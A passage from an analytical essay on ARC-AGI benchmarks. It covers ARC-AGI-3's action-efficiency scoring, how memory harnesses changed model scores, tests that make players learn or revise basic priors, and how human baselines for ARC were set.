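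The Foundation published only 25 games and kept 110 hidden, half semi-private and half fully private, to make practice less useful. ARC-AGI-2, by contrast, has roughly ten public puzzles for every private one. The hidden games are also harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them, so training a model on copies of the public games would cover little of the test.

Developers could still generate a much wider variety of games to train on, since a computer can check a win as easily as a correct grid. The Foundation regards such training as overfitting and tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard. But nobody outside the companies can check whether commercial models were trained this way.

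### How the score works

The ARC-AGI-3 score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions a system uses with a human baseline. To set the baseline, the Foundation has ten members of the public play each game for the first time. For each level, it takes the median number of actions among those who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, it uses the higher of the two middle numbers.

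```
Level score:  S = min(1.15, h / a)²
Game score:   E = the smaller of
                  (Σ w over completed levels) / (Σ w over all levels)
                  (Σ w · S over all levels)   / (Σ w over all levels)
Total score:  T = average of E over all games
```

Here h is the human baseline, a is the number of actions the system takes, and w is the level's weight, which is 1 for the first level, 2 for the second, and so on. A level that the system does not complete scores zero.

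Squaring increases the penalty for wasted actions. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels, which require the player to combine what it has learned, count for more.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. An agent completes the first four levels in 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions and fails the fifth.

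| Level | Weight | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 2.5 and the weights to 15, so the agent gets 16.7% for the game, although it completed four of the five levels. An agent that completes those four levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, but this agent's score is already below that limit.

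Very different agents can get similar scores. An agent that completes all five levels in about 24 or 25 actions each has learned and combined all the rules, but it scores around 17%, like the agent in the table. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 20%, though it may never have needed to combine any rules.

RHAE also does not separate exploration from execution. The agent in the table might have used 30 of its 40 actions on level 4 to find out how something worked and 10 to win, or it might have known what to do from the start and planned a poor route. For people, the Foundation can estimate how many actions go to exploration by comparing first attempts with the fewest actions a player needs once the rules are known.

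ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. A model stopped on level 2 of a five-level game never reaches levels 3 to 5, which make up 80% of the score, so one slow discovery could lose it nearly all its points. The Foundation considers the cutoff's effect on scores negligible, because a model that needed more actions would get less than 4% for the level anyway, but this reasoning leaves out the levels the model never reaches.

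A system can take more actions than people on some levels and still score 100% if it takes sufficiently fewer on others. How many more is unclear, because the Foundation describes a maximum level score of 1.15, but its formula squares that number and allows 1.32. In the five-level game, a player well ahead of people on the first four levels could still score 100% with up to about 12 actions on the last level under the description, or about 17 under the formula. Zeng and colleagues therefore slightly overstate what 100% means when they describe it as human-level efficiency or better on every level, though it does require completing every level of every game.

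### From below 1% to 38%

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the leading models on the semi-private games, at 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%.

In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. According to ARC Prize's *Results* page, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, so a general weakness at combining rules probably doesn't explain the low score.

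OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's search for another explanation. In the attempts OpenAI examined, the model spent a long time on each action and made little progress. OpenAI traced much of this to two features of the official harness.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 frames. Level 6 of the game vc33 takes about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of the level before the model finished it.

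OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings that it uses in its own products. The first keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next. The second, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Together they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. With them, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on ARC Prize's leaderboard had got past the first.

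OpenAI's two runs can be compared with each other because they used the same model and games, but the 38.3% cannot be compared with the official 7.8% because the public games are easier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored nearly two thirds lower when it lost access to its earlier reasoning and older messages, so the low score is poor evidence that the model could not find or combine the rules. But forgetting was not its only problem, since even with that access it scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

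### GPT-6 Astra with and without its reasoning

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, scored close to the maximum in September. ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, using both the Standard harness, where only the model's own notes carry over, and the Provider Adapter, which adds preserved reasoning and compaction. The table rounds costs to the nearest thousand dollars.

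| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard harness: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

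With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected Astra's score. TNW reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. Over the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort, possibly because a model with hidden reasoning switched off does more of its reasoning in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward. At low effort, some of that reasoning would be hidden and not carried forward. If so, the model's score in this harness depends partly on how much of its reasoning appears in the visible reply.

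Better memory does not explain all the progress since July. In the Standard harness, the top score for OpenAI's models on the semi-private games rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra reached 99.9% on the harder semi-private games.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as people do, although it had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even once they could finish the games. If that pattern holds, low scores for leading models mostly reflect levels they never completed.

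The comparison with people still favours the model in one way. RHAE does not count thinking, so a model can work through many possible moves before it makes one without lowering its score. The human players could do the same, but ARC Prize paid them a bonus for finishing games, not for using few actions.

### The scores in November and December

By November, GPT-6.2 had completed every level of all 55 semi-private games with the adapter. The harness still made a large difference. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% in the Standard harness. The harness also affects the ranking, since GPT-6.2 has the top score with an adapter but Claude Fable 5.2 beats it in the Standard harness.

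Success on the static puzzles does not guarantee success in the games. On ARC Prize's results page, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%, but on ARC-AGI-3 they scored 72.44% and 2.55%. The page does not list the harness used for each score, so memory could account for part of this gap. But many other models that solve most of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles also score very low in the games. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3.

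Tufa Labs, which had won the preview with brute force, also won the offline Kaggle contest, scoring 72.56%. No system met the conditions for the $700,000 grand prize. As in the ARC-AGI-2 contest, a leak is very unlikely to explain the result. But the teams built their systems for this test, and the Foundation warns that such a score partly measures the designers' intelligence. The score is therefore strong evidence that a system can play unfamiliar games of this type offline, but weaker evidence about how it would handle an unfamiliar type of task.

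### Whether memory is part of the system

The gap between the harnesses led to a dispute about what ARC Prize should test. OpenAI regards memory as part of the system. It trains its models to reason in private and build on that reasoning later, and ChatGPT and Codex work this way. A harness that discards the reasoning after each action therefore tests the model under conditions its ordinary users never encounter. OpenAI argues that a benchmark score always reflects choices about settings, harness and prompts as well as the model.

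ARC Prize replied that it tests all models in a standard way, without company-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. The Decoder, which reported the reply, said the two sides disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If it did use the older interface, the official harness was less neutral than ARC Prize intended, because the same code would have given some companies' models better memory than others.

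ARC Prize also defends the Standard harness by arguing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. The harness provides all the information a model needs and lets the model decide what to write down. Choosing what to record takes some understanding of the game. A player with that understanding might note "red tile changes my colour", which will matter later, instead of listing the position of every cell.

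Even so, the Provider Adapter is the fairer basis for comparing models with people. The human players remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, and people who could keep only written notes would probably need more actions too. The adapter preserves only what the model has already seen and worked out, so the model still has to discover the rules and combine them.

The Standard harness gives every model the same memory, which is an advantage when ranking different companies' models. The adapters differ between companies, so a higher score may come from a better way of summarising conversations. Since September, ARC Prize has published both scores with labels. It uses the Standard score to compare models under identical conditions, and the adapter score to show how well each model performs with the memory its developer designed for it.

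The Foundation had foreseen part of this dispute in its technical paper on the games, where it expected the best general ideas from outside harnesses to end up inside commercial models. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which began as an outside technique for getting a model to write out its reasoning and led to models such as o1 that do so by themselves. On that view, whether a feature is useful for tasks in general matters more than whether it sits inside or outside the model. Preserved reasoning and compaction are clearly useful in general, since OpenAI developed them for ordinary products.

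### Harnesses that provide a strategy

Other harnesses give a model a strategy as well as a memory. Before the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation had researchers build general harnesses using three public games. It then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, most of which the researchers had not seen. A harness from Duke University let the model run Python code to search its record of the game for what it needed. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

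The Foundation concluded that neither the format nor the model's ability to read the frames limited its performance, since the same model could play TR87 almost perfectly. This conclusion is too strong. Code can count cells and compare frames exactly, so the harness may have helped the model read the grid as well as plan. BP35 might also have been hard to read even with that help.

There is better support for the Foundation's other conclusion, that success with such a harness does not carry over reliably to new games. But the Duke approach did well later in the year, when Alexis Fox, one of the researchers behind the harness, and her co-authors won first place for papers in the 2026 contest. According to Faisal, their method gives the model a complete history of what it saw and did, which it can search with code.

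A harness can even contain the answers. The Foundation released one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying moves people had made. For this reason, the Foundation does not list public-set scores on its official leaderboard.

Schema, the harness that Zeng and colleagues introduced in July, prescribes a way of finding the answers but does not contain them. They compare this method to the work of a physicist. The model must first decide which parts of the frame are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the rules of the game as a program, tests the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and corrects the program when they are wrong. Once the program works, the model can use it to plan its moves.

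In the invented game, the program might start with a rule that each key moves the square one cell. When the square stops at the red wall, the prediction fails and the model has to add a rule about walls. When the square later changes colour and passes through, the model has to add a condition to that rule. By the fourth level, the model could run the program to find out whether pushing the block away first would work, without using any actions.

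With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on the public games than OpenAI's settings had made it do.

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | What the model had | Public games |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's | Preserved reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Schema | A method for writing and testing the rules as a program | 95.35% |

A combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored 98.98% with Schema. Both results are somewhat inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better score. They also used public games, so they could have adjusted the harness to suit those games. These advantages probably can't account for the 57-point gain over OpenAI's result, but they make its exact size uncertain.

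Schema does not tell the model the rules of any game, so GPT-5.6 Sol must have been able to find and combine the rules of most of the public games once it had a good method. Its low official score therefore reflected poor memory and a poor method more than an inability to combine rules. But ARC-AGI-3 is also meant to test whether a system comes up with a method by itself, and human test-takers get no advice to form hypotheses and check them.

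### Astra's notes on the rules

GPT-6 Astra developed a similar way of working without Schema. While using the Standard harness, it kept notes on the objects, their positions, the rules and its unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense.

In the game s5i5, one note listed three changes in order: extend the colour 8 mechanism to length 3, retract the colour 10 mechanism to length 2, then shorten the colour 8 mechanism to length 1. Another note listed which cell coordinates to click for operations such as "rotate". In a different game, Astra recorded the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing, and that it was carrying nothing.

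These notes are more direct evidence of composition than a correct output grid in a static puzzle, where an observer sees only the result and has to guess which operations the solver combined. The plan for s5i5 lists separate operations in order, and the same mechanism has to grow before it can shrink. Astra had to learn those operations by playing the game, because the developers give no instructions and the mechanisms have no names.

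ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way through, then one for combat and one for the patrols, along with one that compared its predictions with what it saw. It added tools as it met new mechanics, and the later levels are supposed to require this kind of accumulation. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, since the human players had neither code nor a notepad.

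These examples are limited evidence because ARC Prize chose them for being striking and did not report how often Astra's notes were correct. A note can also describe a plan that the model does not follow, just as a model's stated rule may not match how it produced its grid. A researcher could test this by changing one rule in the notes before the next turn. If Astra then acted on the false rule, that would show the notes were guiding its play.

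A player may also win with the wrong idea of the game. The Foundation considers an AI system that finds a two-action exploit in a level where people need 20 actions. The system would get the maximum score for that level without learning what the designer meant to teach. Such wins are harder to repeat than a grid that is right by luck, because later levels combine the same mechanics in new ways. A player that skips the lesson in level 2 will probably have to learn it in level 4, where mistakes count for more.

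## Tests in which the priors themselves must be learned

ARC-AGI-3 players have to discover the rules of each game, but they can use core knowledge to do it. In the invented game with the red tile, the player has to find out what the tile does, but can assume that the blue square is still the same square after it moves. Other tests, which we can call prior-learning tests, take away some of these basic ideas or make them wrong, so the player has to learn new ones.

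| Test | Basic ideas, such as objects | Rule of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Static ARC | The solver already has them | The demonstration pairs show it |
| ARC-AGI-3 | The player already has them | The player finds it by acting |
| Prior-learning tests | The player learns or corrects them by acting | The player finds it by acting |

A player may lack a prior, may have it but not see where it applies because the display removes the usual cues, or may have one that is false in the game's world.

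### A game in which core knowledge misleads

Suppose the keys move a blue square, which picks up an invisible charge from a tile. Only a charged square can open the exit. A green square instantly swaps places with the blue one whenever they are in the same row.

A person would probably see something else, because core knowledge includes the principle that objects move along unbroken paths. The square on the left should still be the same square, so it seems to have turned green, while the one on the right has turned blue. The next key press moves the square on the right, so control must have passed to it. Later that square opens the exit, so the charge must have passed to it too. To keep the assumption of unbroken paths, the player has to add separate rules for colour, control and the charge, whereas a single rule is enough without it.

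This suggests that a game requires the player to learn a prior if the simplest accurate account of the game contradicts an idea the player started with. Later levels could contradict other parts of core knowledge. For example, two touching squares could merge into one of the same size, so that counting objects gives the wrong total, and anything left untouched for ten turns could vanish.

One odd device is not enough to make players learn new priors. Many video games have teleporters, and players treat them as exceptions in a world where everything else behaves normally.

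### Removing human priors from a video game

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on such ideas. They built a game with platforms, ladders, spikes, an enemy, and a key that opens a door. They then made versions with different appearances or controls but the same underlying structure and shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

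| Version | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading objects, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space disguised, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
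| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues hidden | About 20 | 40 |

Misleading objects slowed players down more than meaningless ones, so having a false prior was worse than having none. Players also used priors to decide what to do first. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both looked like plain blocks.

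Dubey and colleagues conclude that general priors matter more than specific knowledge, such as what keys are for. They rank the prior that distinct objects are worth exploring as the most important, followed by the prior that things that look alike behave alike. The ranking is less certain than the table makes it look, because the two versions that tested these priors each also included an earlier change. Plain blocks multiplied the original time by 2.4, and adding decoys multiplied it by a further 1.8. The decoys had the larger effect only in minutes added (3.4, against 2.5 for the plain blocks).

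The hardest version also tested patience and memory. So many people gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

To check whether the altered pictures were simply harder to process, Dubey and colleagues tested a program that learned by trial and error. In a smaller game, which people finished in about 3,000 actions, the program needed about 4 million. Hiding what the objects were, where they were, or what the player could climb made no significant difference to the program. It needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. They attribute this to its convolutional network, which processes every part of an image in the same way, so the program had a prior even without any experience of games.

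Today's pretrained models have many more priors. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) describes a system in which a model trained on images and text selects which experiences a game-playing agent learns from. In one test, that model saw altered pictures, such as keys drawn as lava, while the agent's own view of the game stayed the same. The agent learned more slowly and succeeded less often.

Priors can also hurt people's performance. In another small game from the 2018 study, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

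### Building human priors into a machine

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) takes the opposite approach by giving a program human-like priors. The program, EMPA, assumes that the world consists of objects, that objects of the same class behave alike, and that objects affect one another only on contact. It calculates which rules best explain its observations, then deliberately brings together kinds of objects whose contact it has not yet observed. Once it has a likely set of rules, it simulates possible moves to plan a way to win.

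The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple video games, drawn as plain coloured blocks so that players got no clues from the pictures. They measured efficiency as the share of levels completed times the number of levels completed per step. EMPA was within a factor of ten of human efficiency on 79 games. DDQN, a well-known deep-learning program of the time, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games.

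Besides its built-in ideas, EMPA had the advantage of receiving a list of objects and their positions, so it did not have to find them in an image. Its method of exploring was also essential, since it failed badly in many of the games when it explored at random.

EMPA also described its rules in part of the same language that its developers used to write the games. With ten classes of objects, that language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games, so finding the right one is still an achievement. But EMPA could not learn the rule in the game with the swapping squares, however long it played, because it could not express how the squares affect each other without touching. Tsividis and colleagues left open whether their approach would work as well in worlds that match the agent's built-in ideas less closely.

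### Learning a prior over many episodes

Alchemy, a game from DeepMind (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021), tests whether a system can acquire useful priors from experience. The player dips stones into potions to make the stones more valuable. An episode has ten rounds, each with three stones and 12 potions. The potions' effects change between episodes but not within one. There are 167,424 possible combinations of effects and stone values.

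Some principles hold in every episode. Red and green potions, for example, always have opposite effects, whatever those effects are. A player who has learned this from earlier episodes can use it as a prior in a new one, trying the red potion and immediately knowing what the green one does.

The researchers calculated that an ideal player, which knew these principles and worked out the rest from what it saw, would average 284.4 points per episode. A program that used potions at random until a stone reached its highest value averaged 145.7. DeepMind's better agent averaged 156.2 after about 4.4 million training episodes, which closed about 8% of the gap between the random program and the ideal player.

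Alchemy's design lets researchers investigate why the agent did poorly. The agent did no better when it received a list of stones and potions instead of a 3D scene, so vision and movement were not the main problem. Its actions revealed most of the potions' effects, but unlike the ideal player, it used no fewer potions in the last round than in the first. When the researchers told it the effects in the list version, it scored close to the ideal player.

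It also came close without being told, once its training included predicting the number of stones and potions of each type. The original failure is therefore evidence about one agent as trained in 2021, not about a lasting limit of neural networks.

### Exploring before the test

In Alchemy and ARC-AGI-3, players are scored while they explore, so a poor result could come from poor exploration or poor use of what they found. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) separates the two with a method called WorldTest. The player first explores a world with no goal or score and can restart it at any time. The test begins when the player chooses to move on.

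Their AutumnBench applies this method to 43 small grid worlds, with three tasks for each. In the first, the player predicts a hidden part of a frame by choosing from six options. In the second, it must notice when one of the world's rules changes, with partial credit for noticing late and none for a false alarm. In the third, it must bring part of the grid into a target arrangement.

People did better than five leading models of the time on all three tasks. But the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, while each model had a single attempt, and newer models have since replaced all five. The observations about exploration are more useful. People restarted every world at least once, but Claude 4 Sonnet never restarted 31 of the 43 worlds. After restarting, people also repeated more of their previous actions, which may have helped them test one change at a time.

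Some models detected during the test that a rule they had learned no longer fitted but still used it for their predictions, so they failed to revise a fairly new assumption. AutumnBench's worlds are meant to be intuitive to people, so the benchmark mostly relies on existing priors, as ARC-AGI-3 does. It tests whether players can give up a rule they have just learned, which may be much easier than giving up one they have relied on all their lives.

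### Worlds with altered laws

Several tests from 2026 use physics that contradicts what models have learned. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) has 22 simulated worlds in which particles may respond to unusual forces, invisible particles or an extra dimension. The model chooses where to place test particles, observes their paths, and submits a law and an explanation. The instructions warn it that physics may be different.

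Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them within five attempts. Even the best models did worst when they had to discover something hidden, such as an extra kind of particle. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but its explanations hardly improved after four rounds of experiments. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it.

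*SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of familiarity by pairing real scientific laws with altered versions. Given four preset observations, GPT-6 Astra found the exact formula for classic laws in 66.7% of runs but never for their altered versions. When the researchers supplied a formula that combined the classic and altered laws, it succeeded in 88.3% of runs where the altered law was correct. Astra could therefore reject a familiar law when given an alternative, but could not construct the alternative itself from so few observations.

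Zhao and colleagues suggest that knowing the familiar laws hindered the models. But four observations may be too few for anyone to find an unfamiliar formula, while a model that already knows the formula only has to recognise it. Laws published after the models' reported training cutoffs provide a better comparison. Astra recovered 20.8% of these and 9.7% of their altered versions. This gap is much smaller than the one for classic laws, which suggests that Astra succeeded on those largely because it already knew them.

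In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could discover an altered physical law without being warned that there was one. Their test, LongChang, gives a model up to 100 turns to explore a simulated room with balls and boxes. Each of the 14 scenes has one altered law, such as two balls rising when they are close together. GPT-6 Astra discovered the law in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models never did.

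One scene resembles the game with the swapping squares. When a red ball and a blue ball collided, the red ball turned blue and the blue ball turned red. They might have swapped colours, or the collision might have flipped each ball to the other colour. Astra then collided two red balls, and both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

Astra's discovery rate rose to 28.6% when the researchers told it that physics might be altered and gave it a clue about the scene, so failing to look for an altered law was only part of the problem. Raising the turn limit did not help, because Astra usually stopped after about 40 turns even when it had 500.

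The zeros for the other models partly reflect strict marking. Claude Opus 5 identified the law in 16.7% of runs, but the judge, another language model, found that its experiments never fully supported its report. The judge was also an OpenAI model and may have favoured Astra. There is no human score for comparison.

Most of these worlds leave core knowledge largely intact. The balls in LongChang still persist and keep their shape, even when they break the principle that objects affect one another only by contact. So the tests are better evidence of whether a solver can revise its knowledge of physics than of whether it can revise its idea of an object.

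### How much evidence should change a prior

A player who keeps an assumption after one surprise may be reasoning well. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes text puzzles in which this is easy to calculate. A key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, but in a changed world it never does, and the player has to use a hammer. A failed attempt with the key looks the same in both worlds.

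Suppose a player starts 99% sure that the world is normal, and each attempt with the key is independent. The key always fails in the changed world but only 20% of the time in the normal one, so each failure multiplies the odds of a changed world by five.

```
Before any failure:    1 : 99     1% chance of a changed world
After one failure:     5 : 99     about 5%
After two failures:   25 : 99     about 20%
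After three failures: 125 : 99    about 56%
```

This player should try the key again after one failure but suspect a change after three. A player who was 99.99% sure at the start would need six failures to become equally suspicious, and one who had ruled out a changed world would never become suspicious. To judge whether a system gives up its prior too slowly, a tester needs to know how strong that prior should be. The researchers knew this because they had written all of their model's training text.

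They also studied reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Across 400 training runs, a model was more likely to learn to switch tools when more groups of its attempts were expected to include a success with the new tool. If a prior is so strong that the model never tries the hammer, there are no successful attempts with it for training to strengthen.

A harness can help a model revise its assumptions without changing its weights. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that turns surprises into hypotheses and tests them. A rule can guide the model's actions only after several independent observations support it, and the harness narrows or drops the rule if later observations contradict it. In grid worlds whose rules changed without warning, the system dropped outdated rules and recovered. As with ARC-AGI-3, success may therefore depend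 on the harness's method as well as on the model.

### What the different tests can measure

Static ARC gives every solver the same few examples, so it shows whether those examples were enough, not how many the solver needed. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player needs. But the ARC Prize Foundation says the games test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning, and none of these requires a player to give up core knowledge. Prior-learning tests can measure how much contrary evidence a player needs before giving up that knowledge.

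| Test | What it can measure best | What can distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Static ARC | Finding a rule from a few fixed examples | Practice on similar puzzles; errors in reading or writing grids |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Actions needed to find and use a rule | Memory; familiarity with games |
| Prior-learning tests | Evidence needed to learn or revise a basic idea | Memory; patience; how far the solver's own priors happen to fit |

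Familiarity with other games affects play on ARC-AGI-3, even though its designers tried to avoid existing games. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), Liu, Warrier and colleagues recorded people thinking aloud as they played the public games. Players compared a game with something outside it in 37 of 144 completed playthroughs. One mistook an object for a teleport pipe from Mario. Models made such comparisons about as often, and one recognised a resemblance to peg solitaire. The study left out unfinished playthroughs, so it provides little evidence about people who lost patience.

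Of the actions people took to gain information, 40.6% explored something unfamiliar with no particular hypothesis, compared with 10.7% for the models. This could give people an advantage in a world where every familiar hypothesis is wrong. Liu and colleagues recommend that future tests include such worlds. Their example is Mars, a 2024 test in which terrain, characters and the steps needed for a task defy common sense.

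### Whether a test can do without priors

A test can hide or contradict some priors, but it cannot remove all of them. Even in the game with the swapping squares, a player has to assume that the rules will be the same on the next turn and that the screen shows what is happening. Without these assumptions, the player could not use earlier observations to predict what comes next.

It is hard to keep a model from using priors it already has. *PhysGym* (2025) lets researchers withhold the description of a physics problem or the names of its variables, so that a model has to rely more on experiments. But the model may still recognise the problem from its structure. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models often recognised well-known games from disguised rules.

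New names can also introduce new priors. *Lomekwi* (2026), a tool-discovery test, replaced object names with invented words such as "mifkand". One model responded as if it were in a fantasy game, making up magical objects and victory messages. Another set of labels was so hard to keep track of that the test became one of memory, and the model solved none of 40 episodes. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), real words with the wrong meanings lowered performance more than random strings did, much as misleading pictures slowed human players more than plain blocks did.

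ARC avoids some of these problems by stating which priors it assumes. If people and machines both have those priors, a few examples can be enough to suggest a rule, and a failure is less likely to come from a missing basic idea. In a prior-learning test, a low score may mean that the learner is slow or that it has good reason to trust its usual assumptions. Abandoning those assumptions too readily can also lead to errors. LongChang includes a scene with ordinary physics, and the judge rejected 36.1% of the reports on it, either for claiming an altered law or for explaining ordinary physics without enough evidence.

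Because ARC fixes the priors, it cannot show whether a system could have learned them or would stop using them when they no longer worked. A program whose concept of an object cannot change could in principle score 100% on all three versions. In the game with the swapping squares, the same program would need a new exception for every property that changed places.

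## What ARC scores go with in people and in machines

An ARC score alone does not show what else a system can do, and psychologists face the same problem with tests for people. They say a test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the ability it is said to measure, and much of the evidence for this comes from outside the test. If ARC measures a general ability to combine ideas, high scorers should also do well at other tasks that need this ability. If it measures the same ability in people and machines, the same puzzles should be hard for both.

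### What such puzzles measure in people

ARC resembles the figural matrices in intelligence tests. A matrix is typically a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker works out how the figures change along the rows and columns. Psychologists use matrices to measure fluid intelligence because people who do well on them also tend to do well on other unfamiliar reasoning problems, including ones made of words or numbers. Chollet deliberately kept ARC close to this format, but ARC solvers have to build the answer instead of choosing it from a list, as they usually would in a matrix test.

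It is less clear why some people do better on matrices than others. *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning* (2025) examines a theory that divides the work into finding the rules and keeping track of goals and partial results. Keeping track depends on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Weber, Jelen and colleagues study another demand in *Rethinking rule diversity in figural matrices*. A matrix typically has several distinct rules, so the test-taker has to let go of one before looking for the next.

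A more sceptical view is that such puzzles mainly test visual thinking. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theories of intelligence divide mental ability into broad factors and separate visual thinking from fluid reasoning. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* accepts that success on visual tasks may indicate something about intelligence, but argues that science and mathematics depend on conceptual abstraction, which groups things by invisible features such as function.

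Any of these abilities could determine whether a person solves the invented puzzle that requires deleting the smallest object, sliding the rest down and recolouring some of them. One person may never notice the sliding. Others may forget which step comes first, stop looking after finding one rule, or have trouble picturing where the shapes land.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers can give the same people ARC puzzles, verbal reasoning problems and memory tests. If ARC scores correlate with verbal reasoning about as closely as with other picture puzzles, the test probably measures something general. If they correlate mainly with picture puzzles, it measures something narrower. A close correlation with verbal reasoning in people might not hold for machines. For example, a language model can write out partial results, so it may have no trouble with a puzzle that overloads a person's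 working memory.

### How many puzzles an average person solves

Average people solve far fewer ARC puzzles than the published human scores suggest. *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024) reports results from 1,729 people across all 800 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The average score was 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the evaluation puzzles. The evaluation figure is less certain, with an estimated range of 55.9% to 68.9%.

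These people had up to three attempts at each puzzle and were told after each attempt whether it was right. On the training puzzles, they averaged 59.9% with one attempt and 76.2% with up to three. AI systems get two attempts, so a fair human score for comparison would lie between those two figures.

ARC Prize's leaderboard gave a human score of 98% for ARC-AGI-1. The online post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that this score came from one person who took the 100 private puzzles. The leaderboard gave a higher human score, 100%, for ARC-AGI-2, even though that version is much harder for people. By the ARC Prize Foundation's figures, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2. The post argues that the Foundation's technical paper implies a human score of about 53%.

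The 100% for ARC-AGI-2 means only that at least two people solved each puzzle, and the 100% for ARC-AGI-3 means something similar. About ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of these players completed every level on their first encounter with it.

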